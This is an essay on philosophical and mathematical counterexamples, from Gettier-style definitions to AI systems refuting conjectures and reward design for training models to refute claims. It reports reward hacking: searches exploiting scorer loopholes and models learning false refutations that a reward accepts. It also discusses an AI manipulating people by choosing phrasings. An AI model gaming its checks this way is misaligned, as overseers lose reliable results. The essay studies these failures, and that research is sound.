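*Post-Gettier Epistemology* (2019) argues that philosophers who despair at the lack of an accepted definition have missed the point, because failed definitions push them into original thinking about knowledge. *An Oblique Epistemic Defence of Conceptual Analysis* gives the example of Harman, who wanted to explain why someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock doesn't know the time. He suggested that she infers the best explanation of what the clock shows, which includes the false claim that the clock is still running.

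Harman did not settle what knowledge is, but the idea of inference to the best explanation proved useful elsewhere. Scientists reason this way when they infer from their observations that atoms exist, and juries arguably do when deciding whether someone is guilty. Harman later used it in ethics, arguing that we can explain people's moral intuitions without supposing that there are moral facts, so the intuitions are not evidence of such facts. Critics of philosophical method now make a similar argument against relying on verdicts about cases at all.

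The paper compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, in which people pursuing their own interests enrich a whole society without meaning to. Philosophers trying to define knowledge likewise produce ideas that turn out to be valuable for other purposes. One good example does not show that this happens often, and the paper admits that very few of these ideas are valuable and that a full defence would need much more history. Harman might have reached the same idea by thinking only about science. But even if the method deserves the credit, a record of which definitions survived would leave out Harman's contribution.

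### Work that a counterexample does not score

The same is true of other failed theories. Most philosophers now reject Nozick's sensitivity condition, but many still accept his broader idea that knowledge depends on what would happen in other circumstances, and Sosa developed his safety condition from that idea. If we scored theories only by whether they survived, Nozick would get no credit for it.

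Philosophers also make progress by drawing distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ingrid, who ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous but comes to believe it is when a black cat crosses her path. Is her belief justified? She has good reasons for her belief, but she doesn't hold it for those reasons. We can answer the question once we distinguish having a justification from believing something because of it. Ingrid's case shows that someone can have a justification without believing something because of it, but a philosopher still had to see that this was the right way to divide "justified", and that the second sense matters more for knowledge.

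Counterexamples are also a poor guide when every theory faces some. Thomas Kuhn listed five standards for choosing between scientific theories: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness for new research. A counterexample mainly tests a theory's accuracy. Edward Craig gave the other standards more weight when he asked what people need the concept of knowledge for. He answered that it helps them identify reliable informants. His account conflicts with some verdicts about cases, but unlike a list of conditions, it explains why people would have such a concept.

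Sometimes the question is which concept we should use. Many people may think of free will as something that nobody could have in a deterministic universe. If our universe is deterministic, that concept applies to no one. Frank Jackson suggests that we might then adopt a closely related concept that we could still use to decide who is responsible for what. We would adopt the new concept because it gives different verdicts from the old one, so those differences would not count against it. Philosophers call this kind of work conceptual engineering. *Conceptual engineering*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends it as an alternative to "counterexample philosophy".

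A counterexample also depends on people being able to judge whether the concept applies, and in unfamiliar situations they may not be able to. Carlsmith's main example of a concept that AI systems will have to extend to such situations is manipulation. Brainwashing is obviously manipulative, but people are less sure about emotional rhetoric. An AI system that could predict how a person would react to every possible phrasing would have far more control over that person than any teacher or advertiser has. It could not always find out whether a plan was manipulative by asking people, because they might object to one description of the plan and approve of another. Choosing the description could therefore itself be manipulative.

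A definition of manipulation could match everything people think about advertisers and still be wrong about such a system. Two definitions could also give the same verdict on every familiar case and different verdicts on this one. Carlsmith thinks some questions of this kind may have no objectively correct answer. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, where people could extend their existing moral practices in several ways. They might still care a great deal about extending them in their own way, even if they couldn't say what that way was. In such cases, a critic can't refute a proposal just by describing a situation and stating the right verdict, because the proposal is partly a suggestion about what the verdict should be.

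## Machine search for counterexamples in mathematics

Mathematicians also refute general claims with counterexamples, and a computer can often confirm a mathematical counterexample without human judgment. A conjecture is a claim that somebody has proposed but nobody has proved. If a conjecture is about every object of some kind, a program can search for an exception.

### Turning a conjecture into a score

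Many conjectures about graphs are inequalities. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some of them. Suppose someone conjectures that f(G) ≥ g(G) for every graph G, where f and g are numbers that a program can calculate. The program can use f(G) − g(G) as a score, which is negative exactly when G is a counterexample. It then repeats four steps:

1. Generate a batch of graphs.
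2. Calculate the score of each.
3. Keep the graphs with the lowest scores and use them to guide the next batch.
4. Stop if a score falls below zero.

Almost every graph in the early batches will satisfy the inequality, so a pass-or-fail result would give the program no basis for choosing among them. The score shows which graphs came closest to violating it.

Machine search for counterexamples in mathematics is about forty years old. *Reinforcement learning for graph theory, I. Reimplementation of Wagner's approach* (2024) describes an early program, Graffiti, that produced conjectures about graphs, and another, AutoGraphiX, that refuted some of them by trying to minimise or maximise each formula.

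### Wagner's graphs

Wagner (2021), in *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, combined this loop with a neural network. One of the conjectures he tested came from AutoGraphiX itself. It says that in every connected graph with n ≥ 3 vertices,

λ₁ + μ ≥ √(n − 1) + 1

Here μ is the matching number, the largest number of edges you can choose without any two sharing a vertex, and λ₁ is the graph's largest eigenvalue. In a connected graph, λ₁ is the only number for which you can label every vertex with a positive number so that the labels on each vertex's neighbours add up to λ₁ times that vertex's own label.

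A graph with 19 vertices has 171 pairs of vertices, so Wagner could write it as a string of 171 digits, with a 1 for each pair joined by an edge and a 0 for every other pair. There are about 3 × 10⁵¹ such strings, too many to try them all. His network builds a string one digit at a time. Given the digits so far, it outputs a probability that the next one is 1, and the program picks that digit at random using this probability. When the string is complete, the program calculates λ₁ + μ.

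The program learns by the deep cross-entropy method. After each batch, it keeps only the best few per cent of the graphs and adjusts the network slightly, so that it is more likely to make the choices that produced those graphs. The network receives no information about the conjecture except which graphs scored best.

After about 5,000 rounds, which took a few hours on an ordinary computer, the program found a counterexample with 19 vertices. It has two hubs, each with eight leaves, and a middle vertex joined to both hubs. Every edge touches a hub, so at most two edges can be chosen with no vertex in common, and μ = 2. The next table contains the check that λ₁ = √10.

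| Vertex | Its number | Sum of its neighbours' numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Each leaf | 1 | √10, which is √10 × 1 |
| Each hub | √10 | 8 + 2 = 10, which is √10 × √10 |
| The middle vertex | 2 | √10 + √10, which is √10 × 2 |

So λ₁ + μ is about 5.16, but under the conjecture it must be at least √18 + 1, or about 5.24. Stevanović had already refuted the conjecture, but with a graph of 600 vertices.

Removing one leaf from Wagner's graph gives a counterexample with 18 vertices, although he writes that the conjecture appears to be true for graphs with 18 or fewer. For this smaller graph, λ₁² is the larger solution of (x − 8)(x − 9) = 1, so λ₁ is about 3.10. The sum is 5.10, which is below the bound of 5.12 for 18 vertices. Even among graphs this small, a search that finds no counterexample is weak evidence that there is none.

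For a second conjecture, by Aouchiche and Hansen, Wagner changed only the score. The conjecture says that a certain sum, calculated from the distances between vertices, is always positive. After a few days of searching graphs with 30 vertices, the program had found no counterexample, and its lowest sum was about 0.4. But its best graphs all had nearly the same shape, a long path with a star near its middle. Wagner then tried larger graphs of that shape himself and found a counterexample with 203 vertices, a path of 13 vertices with the other 190 attached to a vertex next to its midpoint.

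### Systems that evolve programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for a program that constructs good objects, instead of searching for the objects directly. A language model reads an existing program and its score and proposes a change to the code. The system runs the new version, scores what it produces, and keeps the best programs as starting points for further changes. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that the language model is not retrained on the problem. All the improvement is in the programs. Searching for programs helps when the best object is large but regular, because a few lines of code can describe it.

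AlphaEvolve mostly improves on best known results, and each improvement refutes any claim that the earlier result was the best possible. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it searched for ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, using as few multiplications as possible. It matched the best known result for 38 of 54 sizes and improved on it for 14. One of its methods multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications.

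Searches like this have become cheap. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports breaking ten records for fitting circles into a container, for a total of $28, using a single script that calls a language model once per round. Such searches don't always succeed. In *RadonBench* (2026), a set of geometry problems, the best programs for the three- and four-dimensional versions of one task scored 0.745, short of the required 1, though each search stopped after only 20 changes to the code.

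A search also needs a suitable score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve is meant mainly for problems of constructing an object with good numerical properties. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) warns that if the score doesn't improve smoothly as candidates get better, the search tends to stall or to exploit loopholes in the scoring program. For example, a scorer that rounds its numbers might accept a packing in which the circles slightly overlap.

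### Famous conjectures refuted in 2026

The best-known refutations of 2026 came from language models that worked out mathematical arguments, not from systems that improve a score step by step. Some of their counterexamples are as easy to check as Wagner's graph. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which are rules that use polynomial formulas to send each point to another point. According to the conjecture, if a map's Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. The counterexample is an explicit formula, so you can check it by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, which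 means no other map can undo it.

Other claims cannot be refuted by a single finite object. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this. The conjecture is about what happens as n increases without limit, so counting the pairs in one arrangement cannot show that it is false. A disproof requires an endless family of arrangements and a proof about all of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* gives the mathematician Will Sawin's estimate of the improvement, about one per cent more pairs each time the number of points doubles.

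### Counterexamples that need a proof

To refute Wagner's first conjecture, a graph only has to break one inequality. The invariant subspace problem is harder because of its logical form. It concerns operators, which here are rules that move the points of a space in a linear way without stretching any length by more than some fixed factor. A rotation of ordinary space about an axis is an example, and it maps the axis onto itself. The problem asks whether every operator on a Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles that may have infinitely many dimensions, maps some closed subspace into itself. (The answer has to be something other than the origin or the whole space, and "closed" means that the subspace includes its own limit points.) With T for operators and M for the subspaces that count, the claim and its denial are:

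- Claim: for every T, there is an M that T maps into itself.
- Denial: there is a T such that, for every M, T moves some point of M outside it.

The denial includes a second general claim about every subspace M. Nobody can check infinitely many subspaces one by one, so the operator needs a proof before it can serve as a counterexample.

On 2 December Anthropic published an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, found by a Claude model. Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026) notes that the paper is only five pages long. The paper comes with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of that 3,753-line proof, which three separate proof checkers accepted. Two papers from 2023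 had claimed to prove that no such operator exists, so both must be wrong.

Two days later OpenAI released a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It is a space that can be matched point for point with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere in a continuous way, but never in a smooth way. Proving this requires ruling out every smooth match, because two spaces can be smoothly the same even if one particular match between them isn't smooth. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) illustrates this with y = x³, which matches the number line with itself. The reverse of this match is not smooth at zero, because the graph of the cube root is vertical there, but y = x also matches the two lines and is smooth. Mathematicians can rule out every smooth match at once by showing that the two spaces differ in an invariant, a quantity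 that has to be equal for any two spaces that match smoothly.

OpenAI gave two arguments against the conjecture, each using a different invariant. The Lean proof covers only one of them, which is enough to refute the conjecture, but it doesn't cover OpenAI's further claim that there are infinitely many exotic 4-spheres. Morrison, who helped develop the tools behind the other argument, has started a public project to formalize it in Lean and jokes that it may be nonsense until then (*The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, 2026).

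The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted in October, shows that testing a witness can be useless even when anyone could run it. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" or "false" for n variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis says that for some fixed c > 0, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's algorithm, whose exponent is roughly

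n × log log n / √(log n)

As n grows, this becomes smaller than cn for any fixed c > 0, but extremely slowly. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, and the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. No experiment could show that the algorithm refutes the hypothesis, so the evidence is the proof, which OpenAI formalized in Lean with a slightly weaker bound. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), also has a Lean version. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another a month later.

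Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to show that hundreds of other problems are hard, so they needed a replacement. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose replacing it with a weaker hypothesis from 1990. They prove that this hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no method can reduce the exponent to n raised to a fixed power below 1, such as n^0.99. The new algorithms don't refute this claim, because their exponent is larger than n^0.99 for large n. Many of the old results still hold in a weaker form.

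### Finite objects that nobody can write down

A finite counterexample may need a proof too. Hadwiger's conjecture says that if a graph needs k colours to keep joined vertices from sharing a colour, you can shrink it to k vertices that are all joined to one another by merging connected groups of vertices and discarding what you don't need. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie 2026) surveys 38 of the problems in a large collection of AI-written mathematics that OpenAI released in October, including this conjecture, to which the collection gives a counterexample. The counterexample is a graph with m vertices that needs at least m/2 colours but cannot be shrunk to 0.347m or more mutually joined vertices.

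Anyone who had the graph could check that by calculation, but nobody has it. m is at least 2 to the power of a trillion, a number with about 300 billion digits, and the argument shows that a suitable graph exists without identifying one. The Lean version, which is 276 files long, doesn't produce one either.

A counterexample can also be easy to describe but hard to check. Borsuk's conjecture says that any bounded set in d dimensions can be divided into d + 1 pieces, each with a smaller diameter (the greatest distance between two points) than the whole. Xie describes a set in nine dimensions that needs at least 11 pieces. The set has a short definition, but checking the counterexample requires a proof that none of the infinitely many ways of dividing the set into ten pieces works.

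How easily we can check a counterexample therefore depends on the witness. If a person or program can write it down and calculate every relevant property, no separate proof is needed. Otherwise, the model that finds the witness must also supply a proof, which may take more effort than finding the witness. Once the proof is written in Lean, a computer can check it mechanically.

### What mathematics has that a philosophical case lacks

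The matching number of Wagner's graph follows from a definition that all graph theorists accept, and no one has to use judgment to tell that 5.16 is less than 5.24. If two people get different answers, at least one has made a mistake, and they can find it by going through the calculation. Mathematicians also agree on which steps a proof may take, so a program can check each one.

In Gettier's ten-coins case, someone still has to judge that Smith does not know. Wagner's score also has no obvious counterpart here. A program could count how many people deny that Smith knows, but this would measure agreement, not how close the case comes to refuting the definition.

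Mathematicians still have to judge whether a formal statement means what they intended. Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators without invariant subspaces in the 1980s, but on Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles. A Lean proof about Banach spaces could therefore have been correct but told mathematicians nothing new. Go Check Yourself traced every term in the formal statement back to its definition and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces. It also removed the requirement that the subspaces be closed. The proof then failed, as it should have, because every operator on such a space has invariant subspaces that aren't closed.

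The same danger arises when a critic of a definition of knowledge uses "know" in a different sense from its author, but mathematicians can look up the definition of a Hilbert space. They have not always been able to settle such questions by looking up a definition. In Lakatos's history, people who agreed about every corner and edge of a hollow cube still disputed whether it was a polyhedron.

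## Training models to refute when a program checks the answer

Wagner trained his network on one conjecture at a time. Training a language model to refute claims in general requires thousands of false claims and a program that can check its answers. Two teams built such collections of false claims in 2026. Their models got better at refuting false claims, but one team found that a model trained only to imitate counterexamples could no longer recognise a true claim.

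### Solving problems and refuting wrong answers

In early 2025, language models seemed much better at solving problems than at refuting wrong solutions. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, collected 324 incorrect programs submitted to Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. They gave models each program and the problem it was meant to solve, and asked for an input that would make the program fail. A computer ran the incorrect program and a correct one on that input and compared the outputs. The best models refuted fewer than 9% of the programs, even when they could run code. Judging by competition ratings, they could have solved up to 48% of the problems themselves.

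Baumgaertner and Molyneux describe the opposite in philosophy, where refuting a definition is easier than writing a good one. The comparison is rough, because 48% is an estimate and the programs were only subtly wrong, so few inputs would expose them. But Sinha and colleagues also found that showing a model a correct program barely helped it find where the incorrect one failed. The difference may be partly because a programmer can often work out a correct program from the problem itself, whereas a philosopher with a black-box concept has to test definitions case by case.

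*One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known! Counterexample-Driven Conceptual Reasoning in Mathematical LLMs* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CounterMath, a test in which models judge whether 1,216 statements from textbooks of mathematical counterexamples are true or false. Because most of the statements are true, the score gives equal weight to the true statements and the false ones, so that a model can't do well by always answering "true". OpenAI's o1-preview did best, with 60.1 out of 100. This score measures whether a model can tell that a statement is false, not whether it can refute it. GPT-4o also compared the models' examples with the textbooks' and judged that 39.8% of o1-preview's took the same approach. A valid counterexample that took a different approach could fail this comparison.

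Both sets of results are nearly two years old, and there don't seem to be scores for current models on either test. Models have become much better at proving theorems. On Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), four systems, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, had solved every problem by the end of October. According to Epoch AI, the test has 100 unpublished problems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level, and Lean has to accept the whole proof. The strongest models have also refuted several famous conjectures this year, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to what they can do now.

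### Making a false claim by dropping a hypothesis

In a theorem, a conclusion follows from certain hypotheses. To generate false claims in bulk, developers take existing theorems and delete one hypothesis from each.

For example, one theorem is about minimal polynomials. The minimal polynomial of a number is the polynomial of lowest degree, with rational coefficients and a leading coefficient of 1, that equals zero at that number. Suppose that a and b are rational numbers, and that

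1. a is not the square of a rational number,
2. b is not the square of a rational number, and
3. ab is not the square of a rational number.

Then the minimal polynomial of √a + √b is x⁴ − 2(a + b)x² + (a − b)².

Deleting the first hypothesis makes the claim false, and a = 1, b = 2 is a counterexample. The other hypotheses still hold, because b and ab are both 2, which is not the square of a rational number. The formula gives x⁴ − 6x² + 1. But √1 + √2 = 1 + √2 is also a root of x² − 2x − 1, which has a lower degree, so the formula is wrong.

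Any counterexample to a claim made this way must violate the deleted hypothesis, as a = 1 does here. Otherwise it would also refute the original theorem, which has a proof.

Deleting a hypothesis doesn't always make a theorem false, because the other hypotheses may already imply it. Suppose the theorem had also required a and b to be different. We could delete that requirement and the theorem would still be true, because if a and b were equal, ab would be the square a², which the third hypothesis rules out. Some hypotheses only explain what a symbol stands for, and without them the claim may have no definite meaning.

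### Counterexamples with proofs in Lean

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, used this method to produce 575,000 candidate problems. They trained two small models. The first, based on Qwen3 8B, proposes a counterexample in ordinary language. The second, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B, tries to prove in Lean that the counterexample works. In each round the models attempt about 10,000 problems, Lean checks the proofs, and the results guide further training.

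The reward has two parts, because many attempts would receive nothing if only a complete refutation were rewarded. A proof that the witness refutes the weakened claim receives 0.8, and a proof that it violates the deleted hypothesis receives 0.2. In the polynomial example, a model could receive the 0.2 by proving only that 1 is a square. Models trained with both parts solved about 49% of 3,000 held-out problems on the first attempt, compared with 43% for models trained with only the first part.

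Li and colleagues then tested the trained models on three other sets of problems. The table gives the number solved at the first attempt.

| Source of the false claims | Problems | Best earlier model | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterMath statements translated into Lean | 1,058 | 127 | 222 |
| Faulty steps in attempted proofs | about 3,000 | 144 | 213 |
| Faulty translations of theorems into Lean | about 3,000 | 111 | 174 |

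These are relative gains of 47% to 74%, but the trained models still solved only about a fifth of the CounterMath problems. Some of the unsolved problems may have no solution, because the program that translated the statements made mistakes.

Most of the improvement came from the model that writes proofs. On the held-out problems, the original pair solved 26.2% at the first attempt. Replacing only the proposing model with its trained version raised this to 30.9%, and replacing only the proof-writing model raised it to 47.2%. So the training improved the models' ability to prove that a counterexample works much more than their ability to think of one. This is discouraging for the use of such training in philosophy, where thinking of the case is a large part of the work and people don't use Lean to prove claims such as that Smith lacks knowledge.

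An October 2026 revision of the paper also corrects a mistake in its main illustration. The theorem concerns a sequence of whole numbers and concludes that the fourteenth is not 523. When a hypothesis is dropped, a counterexample must be a sequence whose fourteenth number is 523. In the earlier version, the model was asked for a sequence whose fourteenth number is not 523, and such an answer was labelled correct even though it agrees with the claim it was supposed to refute. Lean can't catch a mistake in the statement itself. The revision doesn't report a new training run, so it is unclear whether other training problems had the same fault. This doubt applies less to the CounterMath result, because its statements came from textbooks.

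A checker can also be too literal about a correctly written claim. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes models that refuted conjectures "exactly as stated" with objects the mathematicians had probably meant to exclude, such as a graph with a single vertex.

### Counterexamples checked by short programs

In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) used short Python programs instead of formal proofs to check counterexamples. They started from 6,748 undergraduate theorems, mostly in algebra, and deleted one hypothesis at a time to get 18,262 candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro then had to judge whether each weakened claim was clear and non-trivial, write a program to check counterexamples to it, and propose a counterexample. It wrote checkers for 12,376 candidates, and further filtering left 4,707, which form a collection called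 SymCE.

SymCE's claims are supposed to be false, but Gemini found a counterexample that passed the checker for only 2,389 of them. All the test problems come from those 2,389. The other 2,318 claims, some of which may be true, made up about two-thirds of the problems in the reinforcement learning stage.

A model answers with one line of Python describing a witness, such as the pair (1, 2). The checker reports whether each remaining hypothesis holds and whether the conclusion fails. The reward is:

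r = α(s/n) + βq + γf − δg − ε(1 − p)

Here s/n is the share of the remaining hypotheses that hold, and the other letters stand for 1 or 0. The value of q is 1 if the conclusion fails, f is 1 if the answer has the right format, g is 1 if the model abstains by answering NONE, and p is 1 if the program can read the witness. Zouak and colleagues compared two sets of weights:

- **Partial credit:** α = 0.25, β = 0.65, γ = 0.10, δ = 0.30, ε = 1.
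- **Outcome-only:** β = 1, ε = 1, and the rest are 0.

The next table applies both to the weakened claim about √a + √b.

| Answer | What the checker finds | Partial credit | Outcome-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 2 | Both remaining hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails | 1.00 | 1 |
| a = 2, b = 3 | Both hypotheses hold, but so does the conclusion | 0.35 | 0 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | The conclusion fails, but so do both hypotheses | 0.75 | 1 |
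| NONE | The model has abstained | −0.20 | 0 |
| Unreadable | Nothing | about −1 | −1 |

The pair a = 1, b = 1 is a false refutation, because the claim covers only numbers for which b and ab are not squares. The outcome-only reward, as the formula is written, does not depend on the claim's hypotheses, so it is as high for this pair as for a real counterexample. The stricter final test counts such answers as failures. They made up about a tenth of the models' test answers after reinforcement learning but almost none before training, so the models may have learned that these answers are rewarded.

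Zouak and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to imitate 1,000 counterexamples, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They repeated the training four times from different random starting points. On 201 new false claims, the original model's success rate was 0.30. Imitation raised it to 0.34, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.49 with partial credit or 0.46 with the outcome-only reward.

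Part of this gain came from answering in a format the checker could read. The original model did this for only 42% of the claims. About 70% of those readable answers were correct, though the model may have finished mainly on the easier problems. Imitation nearly doubled the share of readable answers but hardly changed the success rate, so reinforcement learning must have taught the model more than the format.

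Six commercial models from Google and DeepSeek scored between 0.42 and 0.58 on the same test. These are the most recent scores for refutation, but they probably understate what the models can do. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.43, below the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.58, although Pro had found counterexamples to the same claims when it built the collection. At that stage, it could retry up to five times after seeing error messages, and it had written the checker itself. The systems that solved all of ProofBench could likewise use tools and take up to 40 turns on a problem, so their perfect scores don't show that proving is still easier for models than refuting.

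To test how reliable the checkers were, one of the researchers independently judged 177 of the trained models' witnesses and agreed with 99 of the checkers' 101 acceptances and 74 of their 76 rejections, or 97.7% overall. One of the wrong rejections involved a claim that remained true after a hypothesis was removed. The model correctly answered NONE, but the checker required a counterexample.

Drucker and Mahowald's raters agreed much less often about philosophical counterexamples, but this audit was small and done by one person. With two mistakes in 101 acceptances, the true rate of false acceptances could be as high as about 7%. Zouak and colleagues say they traced none of the mistakes to a faulty checker. That is hard to reconcile with one of the false acceptances, in which the witness met the hypotheses but did not make the conclusion fail.

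### Models that refute true theorems

Training a model to find counterexamples can also teach it to claim counterexamples to true statements. Zouak and colleagues tested this with 347 true theorems. In one version of the test, they asked for a counterexample, using the same prompt as in training. Because the theorems were true, the right answer was NONE. In the other version, they asked directly whether the theorem was true or false. The table gives the averages over the four training runs.

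| Model | False claims refuted | True theorems recognised, training prompt | True theorems recognised, direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| After imitation | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Then reinforcement learning, partial credit | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Then reinforcement learning, outcome-only | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

After imitation training, the model recognised none of the true theorems under the training prompt in any of the four runs. When asked directly in one run, it called 70% of the true theorems false. Gemma-3-4B, a model from a different family, failed in the same way.

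One of the theorems says that, under suitable assumptions, the limit of a sequence of continuous functions is also continuous. The imitation-trained model replied with the functions x, x², x³ and so on, for x between 0 and 1. These converge to a function that is 0 everywhere except at 1, where it jumps to 1. Textbooks use this example to show why the theorem needs its assumptions, but it doesn't satisfy them, so it isn't a counterexample to the theorem. The model had learned what a good counterexample looks like without learning to check whether it refutes the given claim. A philosophy student makes the same mistake by answering every definition of knowledge with the story of the stopped clock, without checking whether it meets the definition's conditions.

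This happened because every example in the imitation data was a false claim with a counterexample, so the model never saw a case where it should offer none. On the false claims, the share of the model's answers that met the remaining hypotheses but left the conclusion true rose from 1% to 31%.

Reinforcement learning also used claims that were supposed to be false, and the model never earned a positive reward for answering NONE. With partial credit, a readable witness that refutes nothing earns between 0.10 and 0.35, while NONE earns −0.20. Offering a readable witness therefore always earns more than abstaining, even when the claim has no counterexample. With the outcome-only reward, a readable witness that refutes nothing and NONE both earn 0, so the model loses nothing by abstaining when it can't find a counterexample. Abstaining also avoids giving an unreadable answer, which earns −1.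 In one run, the outcome-only model abstained on 10% of the false test claims and the partial-credit model on 2%.

Zouak and colleagues attribute the difference to partial credit for meeting the hypotheses, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that credit. The partial-credit reward also subtracts 0.30 when the model abstains. Without the credit for hypotheses, a useless but readable witness would still get 0.10 and NONE would still get −0.20. Without the penalty, NONE would get 0.10 and a witness that met every hypothesis would get 0.35. Either feature could discourage abstaining, and the researchers would have to train models with each one separately to find out which matters more.

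Partial credit can help, since the two-part reward in *Learning to Disprove* led models to refute more claims. But that comparison measured success only on problems that were supposed to have counterexamples, so it could not show whether the models had also become more likely to try to refute true claims.

The partial-credit model still seemed able to tell true theorems from false ones. When asked directly, it recognised 71% of the true theorems, almost as many as the outcome-only model, and it did better than that model in one of the four runs. It mostly went wrong when the prompt asked for a counterexample, so a developer who tested it only with direct questions would miss the problem.

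Whether the outcome-only reward made the model better than the original at recognising true theorems depends on how we score unfinished answers. The original model often ran out of space before reaching a verdict, and the table counts these answers as failures. If we instead take the last "true" or "false" in the text as the verdict, the original model scores 0.86 with the training prompt and the outcome-only model scores 0.69. Neither rule measures the original model fairly, because the strict one counts slow answers as failures and the looser one can count a stray word as a correct verdict. Under both rules, the imitation-trained model scores 0.00 and the models trained with the two rewards differ by about 0.3.

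The outcome-only model's caution also makes it miss counterexamples. On the test problem about √a + √b, the partial-credit model refuted the claim with a = 1 and b = 2, but the outcome-only model answered NONE.

Zouak and colleagues left true theorems out of the training data to study the reward by itself. Most developers would include them and reward the model for answering NONE. They could also penalize a wrong counterexample as much as they reward a right one. If a right counterexample scored 1, a wrong one −1 and NONE 0, a model with probability p of being right would have an expected score of p − (1 − p) for offering one, which is positive only if p is above one half.

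### What the training improves besides refutation

Zouak and colleagues also gave the models four standard mathematics tests that have nothing to do with counterexamples.

| Test | Problems | Original | After imitation | Then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1,319 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 500 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| College mathematics questions from MMLU | 100 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.70–0.72 |
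| AIME 2024 (a harder competition) | 30 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The score on MATH-500 rose from 0.13 to 0.65, but the original model scored so low mainly because it didn't put its answers in the required form. Imitation training fixed much of this and accounts for 42 of the 52 points. GSM8K is a better measure of the real gain, because the original model already formatted its answers correctly there. Imitation didn't help on GSM8K, and reinforcement learning added five points.

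No comparison model received the same amount of training on ordinary mathematics problems, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from learning to refute claims or whether any reinforcement learning with checkable answers would have done as well. The earlier CounterMath study raises a similar question. Li, Kuang and colleagues trained a model on 1,025 proofs that use counterexamples, and its score on MATH, the larger test from which MATH-500 comes, rose from 80.5 to 87.9. But its score on CounterMath, which tests the skill they were trying to teach, rose only from 38.3 to 39.7.

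No published study appears to have tested whether training on mathematical refutation makes a model better at philosophical argument. The closest work uses programs to check arguments. *ArgGYM* (2026) tests models this way on defeasible reasoning, in which new information can undermine a conclusion that was reasonable before.

This training might help with philosophical counterexamples, because in both fields a critic has to check that a case meets every condition in the claim. A model that had learned to do this might stop offering cases that a definition handles correctly. But SymCE's checkers calculate whether a conclusion fails, so the training gives a model no practice in judging whether someone like Smith has knowledge. The training might also lead a model that attacks true theorems to attack good definitions.

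Researchers could test both possibilities by dropping conditions from definitions that nearly everyone accepts. If we delete "unmarried" from "a bachelor is an unmarried man", any married man is a counterexample. A model should refute the shortened definition and accept the full one. To find out whether training on SymCE had helped, researchers would compare the trained model with the original and with one trained on ordinary mathematics problems. Answers to examples this obvious would be easy to mark, but for most philosophical definitions someone would have to judge whether the model's counterexample worked.

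## Rewarding counterexamples that a fallible judge accepts

Developers who train a model to write philosophical counterexamples would have to reward whatever a judge accepts. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts one bad case in ten, and that its mistakes are independent. If a model tries 20 cases against a correct definition, the chance that the judge accepts at least one of them is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

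A judge that accepts only one bad case in a hundred would reduce this to 18%, but the model could make up for that by trying more cases.

False refutations can also outnumber genuine ones among the cases the judge accepts when the definitions are wrong. Suppose that 50 of a model's 1,000 cases are genuine counterexamples, and that the judge accepts 90% of the genuine ones and 10% of the others. It then accepts 45 genuine counterexamples and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of the rewards go to false refutations.

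### How training finds a judge's mistakes

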